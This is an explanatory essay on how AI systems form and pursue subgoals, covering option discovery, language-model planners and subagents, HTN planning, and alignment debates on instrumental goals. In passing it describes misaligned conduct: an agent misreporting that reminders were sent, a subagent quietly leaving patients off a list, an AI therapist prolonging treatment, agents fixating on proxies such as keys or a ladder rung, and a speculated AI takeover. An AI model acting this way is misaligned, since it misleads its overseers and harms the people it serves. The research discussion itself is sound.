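### Learning from the task reward alone

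A program can also learn its options directly from the task reward. To increase that reward, the option-critic method of Bacon and others (2017) adjusts how each option acts and when it stops, without giving any option its own objective. An option becomes more likely to stop in a state where continuing it is worth less than the average over the available options.

Such a program can hardly be said to have subgoals. An observer can note where its options tend to end, and in some experiments they ended at bottlenecks. But no option received a reward for ending there, so reaching those places was only a means to the top-level goal.

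The reward gives the program no reason to keep its options long, since single actions are enough to express the best policy. Options often shrink to one step each, or one option runs for the whole episode. Bacon and others added a penalty for switching options, but a designer has to choose its size. The method also learns little when rewards are rare, which is often when options would help most.

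FeUdal Networks, also from 2017, keep more of Dayan and Hinton's arrangement. A manager learns from the task reward to choose a direction of change, and a worker is rewarded for moving in that direction. However, the worker also receives the task reward, which it would not under Dayan and Hinton's principle of reward hiding.

### From small grids to Atari games

Early spectral methods needed a complete map of the environment or something close to it. In 2017, Machado and colleagues used the memory contents of an Atari console instead. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one of their options scored 28 points, close to the best programs of the time, though they had built it without using the game's score. They found this option by examining all 1,024 that the method produced. A program would need the score to learn which one to use.

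More recent systems work from images and discover options while learning when to use them. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) describe a program that estimates how novel each state is. It considers creating a subgoal when an exploratory run reaches a state at least one standard deviation more novel than average. Earlier programs would usually have tried to return to that exact state, so a robot trying to pick up a cup again would also have had to put everything else on the table back where it was.

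To form a subgoal, Bagaria and colleagues' program compares a novel state with less novel ones from around the same time, identifies which parts of the image account for the difference, and ignores the rest. In a game with a locked room, for example, one subgoal was to enter the room containing a ball, wherever the key was.

They tested their program in three environments. KeyCorridor is a set of rooms with a key and a locked door, the second was a visual version of Dietterich's taxi problem, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which rewards are rare. They compared the program with two that had no hierarchy, one of which received a bonus for novelty, and with a hierarchical program that found subgoals in the same way but had to match the whole image. Over five runs per program, theirs had the best final score in all three environments. The whole-image program beat the one with the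 novelty bonus only in KeyCorridor.

That comparison has a weakness, because a program that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less and may find worse ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both hierarchical programs the same fixed set of novel states from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The program that matched only the relevant parts of the image scored about 1,100, and the one that matched the whole image scored 0. The test used only four runs and one game, but a gap that large is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that whether a discovered state is useful as a subgoal can depend on how much of it the program tries to match.

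*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested Wayfarer, a spectral program, on ten Atari games that have been especially hard for other programs. One network learns the slow directions from the images, a second learns a pair of options for each direction, and a third chooses among those options and the single actions. Only the third network learns from the game's score. An option earns reward for moving along its direction and has a fixed chance of stopping at every step, so it has no particular place to reach.

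After 200 million frames, Wayfarer's scores across the games had a median of 0.69 and a mean of 0.54, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. It did better overall than Rainbow and IQN, two strong programs without options, and about as well as DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and collects experience from several copies at once. In a shorter test with three runs per game, learning options multiplied the median score by 2.51 but the mean by only 1.21, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on which average is used.

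Some individual options accomplished difficult things. In *Private Eye*, one took the detective all the way to a gun he needs for the case, a trip that would take about 600 correct decisions using single actions. In *Pitfall!*, options crossed a deadly puddle and climbed back out of holes within the first fifth of training. But neither Wayfarer nor the programs it was compared with ever achieved a positive score in that game, so these skills were no use for its top-level goal, or at least Wayfarer found no use for them.

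### Who chose these subgoals?

No designer told Wayfarer to get the gun, but Lintunen and Machado decided that slow directions were worth following and which ones should count. A countdown timer changes slowly, and an option that followed it could earn reward just for waiting. They therefore trained the first network to predict the player's actions as well, which pushes it towards the parts of the image that the player can affect. By adding this term to the training objective, they made a judgement about what is worth aiming at.

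Bagaria and colleagues' program doesn't have that restriction, and some of its subgoals depend on where moving enemies are. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it also divides images into parts with a ready-made model that tends to pick out distinct objects, so it is more likely to find "sword near the skulls" than a goal that doesn't correspond to any object. Other designers limit the possible goals more openly, for instance by defining each one as a position on a map. The subgoals a system finds also depend on its training environment. If the small grid had a second doorway between B and E, X would no longer lie on every route between the rooms.

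Designers who use these methods therefore no longer choose each subgoal, but they still choose the criterion, the representation and the environment, which together strongly influence what the program finds. They may not be able to predict the result. Bagaria and colleagues' program produced around 200 options in *Montezuma's Revenge* alone.

The top-level goal shapes the options in skill chaining and the option-critic, but it has no influence on which options the program learns in the plain versions of the spectral and empowerment methods. Strictly speaking, corner A isn't a subgoal when the robot first learns to reach it, because the robot hasn't adopted it as a means to anything. It becomes one only if a higher-level policy later learns to go there because doing so helps achieve the top-level goal.

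A clinic agent trained for empowerment in a copy of the booking system might learn to fill Thursday's list, empty it or reverse its order, just because each of these leaves a different record. The agent would already have these skills by the time the manager asked for 10%, and her target would affect which of them it used.

Klissarov and colleagues report that work by Sutton and others in 2023 found options much more effective for planning when they take account of the task's reward than when they ignore it. Their overview concludes that it is "still not clear what constitutes good structure". Most criteria are proxies for benefits such as faster learning or better exploration, usually without a formal connection to those benefits. The methods are also hard to compare because their aims differ so much, and the overview leaves open whether one general method could exist.

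Some researchers have tried to optimise the real benefit directly. Jinnai and others looked for the set of at most $k$ options that would let a planning algorithm finish in the fewest steps. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even when every move has a certain result, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Solway and others defined the best hierarchy as the one that makes new tasks easiest to learn, but their definition depends on which tasks the program should expect and how likely each one is. If every future task in the small grid kept the robot in the left-hand room, learning to reach the doorway would not help it.

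## What changes when a language model writes the plan?

A discovery algorithm often has to choose subgoals before the task is specified, whereas a language model can write subgoals for a particular task, in ordinary words, after receiving the instruction. The model then passes each subgoal to whatever will carry it out, such as a later call to the same model, a smaller and cheaper model, or another agent with its own tools.

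Suppose the clinic's agent turns the manager's 10% goal into a list that includes "Send every patient booked for Thursday a reminder by noon on Tuesday". It passes this instruction to a second agent that runs the messaging system. Nobody has told the messaging agent about any higher goal, so the reminder is its top-level goal, even though it is well below the manager's. The planning agent is therefore the manager's executor and the messaging agent's principal. The messaging agent still has to choose the wording and decide what to do about phone numbers that no longer work, so it too sets ends that nobody above it has stated.

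It also has to interpret the sentence. A program can usually test exactly whether a subgoal in an HTN planner or an option has been met. "Send a reminder" is less exact, since a message to a disconnected number might or might not count.

### One subgoal from start to finish

*ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that operates Android phones with two models. The larger, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes the subgoals, and the smaller, GPT-6 Luna, chooses each tap or text entry. A subgoal consists of an objective, a stopping condition that Luna can check on the screen, and any text to enter. For example, a subgoal for recording an expense might be to fill in the form and stop when the saved expense appears, with "307.01" as the text for the field "Amount". An ordinary program lists the actions available on the current screen, and Luna picks one. Luna can also pick DONE if the stopping condition holds,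 or BREAK if it can't continue.

Luna's input includes the subgoal, the screen and its previous actions on that subgoal, but not the user's original instruction. When Luna picks DONE, the program runs some checks, such as whether the required text is in place, and then gives Luna the next subgoal without calling Sol. If Luna picks BREAK, gets stuck or uses up its limit of 12 actions, Sol is given the screen and can rewrite the subgoal, a step called Rescue. When Luna has finished the whole list, Sol compares the result with the user's instruction and either ends the task or adds more subgoals, a step called Review.

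In one expense task, Luna returned control because it couldn't work out what the screen required. Sol replaced the subgoal with one that began "Swipe left once" and ended "stop without saving". The user wanted the expense saved, so the instruction to stop without saving, taken alone, appears to contradict the goal it served.

Zhang tested the system on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 types of phone task, with three versions of each. The table shows success rates under a generous time limit.

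| Version of the system | Success |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.3% |
| Sol replaces Luna but keeps the subgoals, Rescue and Review | 96.8% |
| Sol chooses every action, with no subgoals, Rescue or Review | 79.9% |
| No Review | 74.4% |
| No Rescue | 60.3% |
| Luna gets the whole task as one subgoal, with no help from Sol | 16.7% |

Replacing Luna with the larger model made almost no difference, so a small model seems to be enough once the subgoals are narrow. The 16.7% figure overstates how much Luna lost by having no plan, because without Sol, Luna also had no text to enter. Similarly, the 79.9% figure doesn't isolate the value of subgoals, because that version also lost Rescue and Review.

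Without Review, the system sometimes completed every subgoal and still failed the task. Excluding tasks that asked a question, it reached the end of its list of subgoals in 254 runs, and in 58 of them (23%) it had not done what the user asked. The complete system succeeded in 56 of those 58 cases.

Reviews added subgoals in 215 of the complete system's 348 runs. An addition doesn't necessarily mean the original plan was wrong, because Sol's instructions are to end a plan at any screen it needs to read and to write the rest afterwards. A user who approved Sol's first list would often have approved only the beginning of the plan.

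Rescue works best if the receiving model detects when it is stuck. Luna picked BREAK an average of 0.85 times per task. When Zhang replaced Luna with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the average fell to 0.02 and success fell to 89.9%. On tasks that both versions solved, Qwen took about six more actions.

### When subgoals mislead

ScopeAct's planner stays available throughout a task, but in *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) used a language model only once, before training began. They tested their method on TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft in which a program has to gather materials and craft them into a target item. They showed the language model 50 example games and asked it to write two short programs, one to divide any example game into subgoals and the other to check whether a player has reached a given subgoal.

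Lu and colleagues then trained two small networks on the results. A "manager" learned to propose subgoals and an "employee" learned to reach them, first by copying the examples and then by trial and error in a simulation. In training, the employee succeeded if it reached its subgoal, but the manager succeeded only if the final item was made. This is close to Dayan and Hinton's arrangement, except that the first subgoals came from a language model.

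In one example game, the player makes birch trapdoors. One log makes four planks, and the recipe needs six. The language model's program gave the subgoals "one log", "six planks" and "one trapdoor". Lu and colleagues also wrote their own rule, which set each subgoal to everything the player was carrying after a crafting step: four planks and a log, then eight planks, then two trapdoors and two planks. They consider their subgoals easier to interpret. In this example the model's list seems at least as clear, although one log isn't enough for six planks and the player would have to fetch another.

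To test whether the content of the subgoals mattered, they also replaced some item names in the model's subgoals with randomly chosen names, which they kept fixed throughout training and testing. They didn't change the final goal.

| Subgoals | Games won |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 58% |
| Language model's program | 56% |
| None (one network pursues the final item) | 28% |
| Language model's, with 25% of item names changed | 9% |
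| Language model's, with all item names changed | 2% |

The model's subgoals doubled the success rate and did about as well as the hand-written ones. Lu and colleagues set aside 1,000 games for testing, so the two-point gap between the two sets of subgoals could easily be chance. But changing only a quarter of the names made the subgoals much worse than having none. At that level the employee reached 29% of its subgoals, so it usually failed to get the wrong item, rather than getting it and finding it useless. A subgoal can therefore do harm even if the employee never reaches it, because trying uses up the available time.

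Good subgoals also did badly without the manager to revise them. When the employee followed a fixed list of hand-written subgoals, it won only 24% of games, slightly fewer than the network with no subgoals. Any mistake left it with the wrong materials for the rest of the list. The trained manager could respond to a mistake by proposing an easier subgoal, so by the end of training the subgoals in use were no longer exactly those of the language model.

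These results come from one simple game with an exact test for every subgoal. A messaging agent at the clinic could report that it had reminded everyone even though half the phone numbers were out of date, and a planning agent that trusted the report would move on to the next item.

### What the receiving agent doesn't know

Larger systems let one model set up a team. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 problems of eight kinds, including long calculations, web research and finding the cause of a software failure. A main agent divides up the problem and creates subagents, giving each a role, a model, some tools and written instructions. It then combines their results. It can't use tools or answer the question itself, and part of the material is hidden from it, so it is much like Anscombe's director who never sees the building site.

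The best main agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 out of 100. It scored 88 on downloading the right set of files but only 10 on finding the cause of a failure, which was still the highest score on that task. Newer models have since overtaken all those tested, so these scores are probably out of date. The benefit of dividing the work may last longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 when it directed a team drawn from a pool of small models that included itself.

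Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each main agent divided the problem, assigned the parts and combined the answers. Combining the answers consistently received the lowest grades, so it was apparently harder than dividing the problem.

A main agent also has to know what its subagents are good at. When Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs, its score for finding the cause of a failure rose from 10 to 16.4. When the notes left out each model's strengths and weaknesses, the score rose only to 12.6. In ScopeAct, Zhang supplied this knowledge directly by telling Sol never to ask Luna to read, compare or count.

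The subagent usually knows less about the main agent's purpose. From its own instructions alone, it can't tell whether they still serve the original task or whether it would have objected to that task. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that models' safety behaviour when working alone does not reliably carry over to delegation, although delegation acted as a filter for some models.

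The same gap can affect ordinary work. Suppose the clinic's planning agent asks a records agent to list everyone who has missed three appointments since January. The planning agent might use the list to offer these patients a lift or to stop booking them. The records agent would produce the same list either way. If the request included the plan to stop booking them, the records agent might point out that one patient had spent those months in hospital.

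The planning agent could prevent this by adding its reason to the instruction. Language makes this easy, whereas the sub-managers in feudal learning had no access to the goal above their own. But an agent that knows the reason may also start to pursue it in its own way, for example by leaving off the list people it thinks the clinic should keep. The subordinate would then be less predictable, and the planning agent might not find out that the list was incomplete.

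### Checking the model's steps exactly

Sol's Review is another judgement by a language model. A symbolic planner can check a plan exactly if people have described the actions and goals precisely. *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) presents an HTN planner that uses its designers' methods where it can and asks ChatGPT for a sequence of actions where no method works.

An ordinary HTN planner found no plan for the patient with a bicycle and only $2. ChatHTN would query the language model, which could suggest cycling because cycling is on the list of actions. If she had $20, the planner would use the taxi or the bus without querying the model.

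The model's answer may be wrong, so ChatHTN adds a "verifier task" after the suggested steps. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and can be taken only if the task's intended effects hold (here, that the patient is at the clinic). If they don't, the planner rejects the steps. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues show that any plan ChatHTN returns must therefore achieve its tasks. They also put verifiers after the hand-written methods, because methods that had worked together sometimes produced wrong plans when mixed with ChatGPT's steps.

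ChatHTN may still fail to find a plan. ChatGPT rarely gave the same answer twice to the same prompt, even at the setting that minimises randomness, and the planner sometimes failed on a problem in one attempt but solved it in another. The researchers allowed the planner five attempts at each problem.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, made the planner keep successful answers as new methods. Suppose the language model suggests that the patient unlock her bicycle and cycle to the clinic. To find out when these steps would work again, the planner goes through them backwards from "at the clinic". At each action it removes the conditions that the action brings about and adds the conditions that the action needs:

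```
Wanted at the end:        at the clinic
Needed before cycling:    at home, bicycle at home, bicycle unlocked
Needed before unlocking:  at home, bicycle at home, has the key
```

The last line gives the new method's preconditions. The planner then replaces this patient, her home and the clinic with variables, so the method applies to anyone in the same situation.

In tests with package deliveries and rescue missions, this reduced the number of calls to ChatGPT, and the planner solved at least as many problems as before. The planner did worst when the missing method was the one for the whole task, since ChatGPT then had to write a long plan without a mistake. The learned methods are also rigid, so one learned from a case with two survivors rescues exactly two.

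Language models have had more trouble writing a planner's entire description of a problem. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) used a simple procedure to turn plain-language problems into planning files. Only 1% of the hierarchical versions were syntactically valid, compared with 20% of the non-hierarchical ones. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) took a more modest approach in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, letting the model guide the search and leaving the methods to the designers.

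The strongest guarantee so far comes from Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol to write a program that solves every problem of a given kind, and a proof that it does. They then checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They obtained a program with a valid proof for 12 of 13 standard kinds of problem. People still had to specify which problems counted as valid and which facts always held in them.

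In one kind of problem, a man walks down a one-way path to a gate, where he must tighten some loose nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. He can solve every such problem by picking up all the spanners on the way and using a different one for each nut. A proof of this strategy would guarantee that every nut ends up tight. If there were 50 spanners and two nuts, the proof would not show whether anybody minds the man taking the 48 he doesn't need, because the goal is only to tighten the nuts.

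### Three authors of subgoals

The table compares a designer who writes methods, an algorithm that discovers options and a language model that writes a plan for each task.

| | Designer | Discovery algorithm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the subgoals beforehand? | Anyone who can read the methods | Engineers, after training, though many options have no readable description | Anyone, if the model writes the whole plan before acting |
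| Do they repeat from run to run? | Yes, if the planner makes its choices in a fixed order | Yes after training, but retraining may produce different ones | Often not, unless the system stores them |
| What guarantees do they carry? | Every plan follows the methods, which may themselves be wrong | Sometimes a result about exploration or learning speed, seldom about a particular task | None alone, but a planner or proof checker can guarantee stated conditions |
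| Where do their preferences come from? | The designer's knowledge and aims when writing | The criterion, the representation and the training environment | The model's training, its instructions and any examples |

A language model's plan is often the easiest kind to read, but only if the model writes it before the work starts. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant in which a language model first lists all the tasks and their dependencies, and a scheduler with fixed rules then runs them. A manager could read that plan and stop it. Zhu and colleagues add that in other systems the supposed coordinator often does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a plan that anyone could check.

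Even a complete written plan leaves out the choices of the agents that receive its parts. When the manager approves "remind patients two days ahead", she hasn't seen the messages. Approval is also less useful because the same instruction could produce a different plan on Tuesday from the one she approved on Monday. Storing the approved plan would solve this, but the stored plan could become out of date, like any designer's method.

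A language model's preferences are the hardest to trace to their source. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe ChatGPT's output as plausible plans for kinds of task that appeared in its training data. If that is right, a model would probably suggest that the clinic manager send reminders because clinics often use them, whether or not they suit her patients.

The people who build the system add their own preferences. Zhang instructs Sol to take the shortest route, and to treat "this Friday" as the next Friday and never as today. A user who asks on a Friday morning for a calendar entry "this Friday" should therefore get one for the following week, because of a rule she has probably never seen.

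## Is a subgoal the same kind of thing as the goal above it?

The clinic's messaging agent receives "send every patient a reminder" as a sentence, just as the planning agent above it received "cut missed appointments to 10%". In a planner that works with subgoals, the goal and its subgoals are all conditions to make true, and in reinforcement learning they are all numbers to maximise. None of these formats marks which items are means and which are ends. This seems to support the stronger reading of the claim that means are also ends, which says the two differ only in position. The relational reading allows other differences, which several writers on AI have tried to identify.

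### When the reason disappears

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the simplest argument for a difference in kind. He describes someone who wants chocolate, decides to drive to the supermarket for it, and puts his car keys in his pocket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, he takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza instead. He no longer wants the keys in his pocket, though he still wants chocolate.

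On this account, an instrumental goal is worth pursuing only while one expects it to lead to something else, so a change of belief is enough to remove it. A terminal goal needs no such expectation. Yudkowsky makes the point precise with a small model of a decision. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} U(o)\,P(o \mid a)$$

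where $U(o)$ is the utility of an outcome and $P(o \mid a)$ is its probability if he takes that action. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. If he thinks she has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives her the drug. If he came to believe that the drug causes pneumonia, and the probabilities changed places, he would withhold it. His utilities would be the same as before.

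Yudkowsky recognises the objection that even this goal seems to depend on its consequences, since the man would also give up saving his sister if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Yudkowsky answers that an outcome includes everything that follows, so "she lives" and "she lives and the Earth is destroyed" are different outcomes with different utilities. This preserves the definition, but it means that a person may give up a terminal goal when it conflicts with something more important. The difference from a subgoal is that he doesn't give it up just because it achieves nothing further.

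The model has no subgoals, because each action leads straight to an outcome. Subgoals appear once the model includes intermediate events, if one of those events tends to produce the desired outcome however it comes about. Getting into a car is usually a step towards the supermarket, so a planner can aim for that without recalculating the whole trip. But nobody would tear off the car door with a steam shovel to get in. Yudkowsky treats a subgoal as a shortcut in a calculation, which a good planner abandons where it stops working. If the clinic agent reasoned this way, it would stop sending reminders as soon as it learned that its patients never read their messages.

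That describes an ideal planner, and Yudkowsky doubts that people come close to it. He writes that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, although most people who want to ban guns want to do so for the sake of something like saving lives.

### The limits on a subgoal

In January 2025 two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and David Lorell, argued that the difference also affects what a goal permits. They imagine a man whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, he doesn't care if the oven melts or the leftover eggs smash on the floor. But he has no cocoa, so getting some becomes a subgoal, and while he pursues it he still needs the oven and the eggs. The subgoal therefore has an unstated limit, which is that he has to get cocoa without making the rest of the plan much harder.

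In their second example, a customer orders the same cake from a chef who cares only about the restaurant's long-term success. She doesn't know what later customers will want, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that another dish might need. Other chefs are working around her, so she puts the leftover eggs where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Almost every dish needs clean plates and counter space. A chef who wanted only this cake might take all the plates and space at the start, but she leaves them free and wipes down a counter for the others when she is well placed to.

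Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI with only instrumental goals and no terminal goal. They hope such an AI would keep out of other people's way, make its actions easy to follow and accept correction, a combination researchers call corrigibility.

However, the two bakers differ in two ways. The man's cake is a terminal goal, and it is also his only goal. If he also wanted a tidy kitchen for its own sake, he would take care of the kitchen while baking, and the cake would still be an end in itself. So the limits come from having other goals. A subgoal always comes with at least one other goal, the one it serves, so limits are good but not conclusive evidence that a goal is instrumental.

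Max Harms, another alignment researcher, made a related objection to the restaurant example. The chefs all want the restaurant to succeed, and any two agents who know they share an end would want to coordinate and keep each other informed. On his view, the good behaviour comes from the shared end, and the idea of an instrumental goal adds nothing to the explanation. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the chef might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Harms predicts that an AI without terminal goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and he sees no reason for it to respect agents who want something else.

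Wentworth replied that turning everything into computers would obstruct many other goals. If most subgoals have similar limits, an agent that kept to those limits wouldn't do it. Harms found this interesting but doubted that fixed limits would work, since they tend to be either easy to get around or so strict that they prevent normal action. He would rather have an agent that knows roughly how reversible its actions ought to be, and stops to ask its principal when an action looks unusual.

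Another participant in the discussion mentioned a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. This stops all the other chefs from working, but it may be the best thing for the restaurant. The example supports Harms, because it means nobody can work out the right limits on a subgoal without knowing what the subgoal is for.

The clinic manager wants the 10% for some further purpose, which limits how she would want it reached. The agent has no goal above the 10%, so those limits can be lost even though both would write the goal down in the same words. If the agent pursues it the way the first man pursues his cake, the patients it drops matter no more than his leftover eggs. Reward hiding in feudal learning creates the same situation on purpose, since a sub-manager gains nothing by considering what its order is for.

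### Goals that other goals depend on

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that terminal goals are a separate kind of goal. He imagines sorting genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which the organism passes on for their own sake. No gene is really terminal, but treating the genes for chlorophyll as terminal would correctly predict that other genes will evolve in whatever ways help to pass them on. The chlorophyll genes hardly ever change because they evolved early and many later genes depend on them, so evolution can't easily replace them without breaking something else.

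Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People start with a few early values and find strategies for serving them. Those strategies become fixed, and people then find further strategies for serving those. He would describe the result by asking which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced.

This fits some goals that Yudkowsky's account handles badly. Suppose the clinic has hired someone to make reminder calls, signed a telephone contract and arranged its rotas around the calls. Nobody there values a phone call for its own sake, but the clinic might keep making the calls for years after they stopped helping, because so much else depends on them that they are hard to replace.

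But a goal can be hard to replace without being desired for itself. One reply to Ngo was that many people never grow to love their jobs, however long they do them, and that people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it. Another compared eating spinach for health with eating chocolate for the taste. Someone who wants spinach only because they think it is healthy is making a mistake if it isn't, and has a reason to stop eating it on finding out, whereas liking chocolate doesn't depend on a belief about its effects. Ranking goals by power leaves out whether a desire can rest on a factual error.

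A third reply compared goals to the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. The founders can usually fire anyone who stops being useful, but sometimes an employee is hard to remove, or the staff end up telling the founders what to do. But founders who could prevent this without giving anything up might well want to. Ngo's description may therefore be accurate about people as they are but not a guide to how their goals ought to be arranged.

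His account does suggest that a subgoal can depend on the goal above it to varying degrees. How much of that dependence can a subgoal lose before it causes trouble?

### A small reward for the means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI assistant that learns what Alice wants from her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream, but her choice doesn't show whether she prefers the taste or dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

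In their terms, the reward $r$ of a state is what it is worth in itself, and its value $V_*$ reflects the rewards that an agent acting optimally can expect from that state onwards, compared with the long-run average. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if

$$c\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some positive number $c$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only change the scale and the zero point, which don't affect what the agent prefers. The degree of conflation is $\beta$. Near 0, the learned reward is almost correct. At 1, it consists entirely of value, so a state that is useful only for what comes next counts as good in itself.

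Their example has three states, with the true rewards in brackets:

```
common state (0) --> instrumental goal (-1) --> terminal goal (M)
       ^                                              |
       +----------------------------------------------+
```

In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move on. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with only a small probability, $\epsilon$. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

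Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99. That is 0.97 per step, the best the agent can do. The worst it can do is stop at the instrumental goal, where it earns −1 at every step.

Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal now receives 1 at every step, while a full round brings 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step. The agent therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. If it moved on, it would receive the 100 but then go about 100 steps without any reward.

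The same thing happens if the learned reward mixes in a little value. With the common state's value set at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 97.06 and the terminal goal 99.03. The instrumental goal's value is nearly as high because it is only one step away. The table applies the definition with $c = 1$ and $k = 0$.

| Degree of conflation, $\beta$ | Learned reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Learned reward per step for full rounds | True reward per step for what the agent chooses |
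|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | 97.06 | 1.92 | −1 |

The error does no harm while $\beta$ is below about 0.02, but just above that value the agent switches from the best possible policy to the worst.

Marklund and colleagues proved that this can happen at any degree of conflation, however slight, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof, in an extended version of the paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), uses an $M$ greater than $9/\beta^2$. For $\beta = 0.03$, that means an $M$ above 10,000, so the agent can get stuck at values of $M$ well below those for which the theorem guarantees it.

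The numbers depend heavily on how long the agent has to wait for another chance. If it could leave the common state in two steps on average, with $M$ still at 100, $\beta$ would have to exceed about 0.58 before the agent stopped at the instrumental goal. The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to the states with high rewards but can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward.

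### How a reward comes to include value

Conflation can arise from the standard way of learning rewards from human judgements, which Christiano and others introduced in 2017. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the algorithm assumes she tends to choose the one with the higher total reward. But she may also consider where each clip leaves the agent. Suppose both clips start in the same state and show one step. The reward for the starting state is the same in both, so her choice depends only on how promising the two final states look, and the algorithm records that promise as reward.

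Marklund and colleagues proved that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant when unlimited comparisons of this kind link all the states. That makes $\beta$ equal to 1. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 if $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, an $M$ of 1.02 is enough. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

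Their theorem about slight conflation covers only their example, and they expect real learned rewards to be less tidy than the definition requires. Their best evidence from a trained agent is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others with *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, and a recording shows the learned reward rising as it climbed. This is one agent in one game, but it failed in the way one would expect from the theory.

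They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, and then for longer and longer. An AI that had learned to treat each short success as good in itself might keep asking for only one minute, since a cured patient would stop coming. A provider could correct this fault once somebody spotted it, but the AI might then start treating another intermediate step as good in itself.

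Using value as the reward did help Dietterich's robot, which chose the right door only after the programmer set each door's reward to the value of the rest of the journey. It helped because the robot's subtask ended at the door, so the robot received the reward only once. The agent in the three-state example is rewarded again at every step it stays.

Ng, Harada and Russell had found a general remedy in 1999, which is to reward changes in value. In the three-state example, the agent would get a bonus of 97.06 for reaching the instrumental goal, nothing for staying, 1.97 for going on to the terminal goal, and −99.03 for returning to the common state. The bonuses for a full round add up to zero, even if the designer guessed the values wrongly, so they can guide the agent while it learns without changing which policy is best. This method rewards the agent for reaching the instrumental goal, which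 treats that state as a means, rather than for being there, which would treat it as an end.

### Keys with nothing to open

An agent can come to pursue a means for its own sake even when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so at least half of the test keys were useless.

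The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. It could still find its way around the maze and open chests. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

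The training mazes explain how this could happen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a later version of the game in which some levels have three keys and ten chests and others have the reverse. When keys are scarce, an agent that pursues only chests behaves almost exactly like one that also pursues keys, because every key will open a chest. When keys are plentiful, the agent that also pursues keys makes long detours to collect them. An agent trained only on levels with scarce keys therefore gets very little feedback that would teach it to stop collecting keys. It also comes across keys more often than it opens chests, which may make keys the easier goal to learn.

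Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour and graph the agent's average reward, which was much lower in the test than in training. They don't give the share of runs in which it happened, and they allow that some other goal might explain what the agent did. In a related experiment, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end ran to that end even when the coin was somewhere else. They did this much less often when the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. A few training cases in which following the proxy doesn't achieve the goal may therefore be enough to teach an agent which one to pursue.

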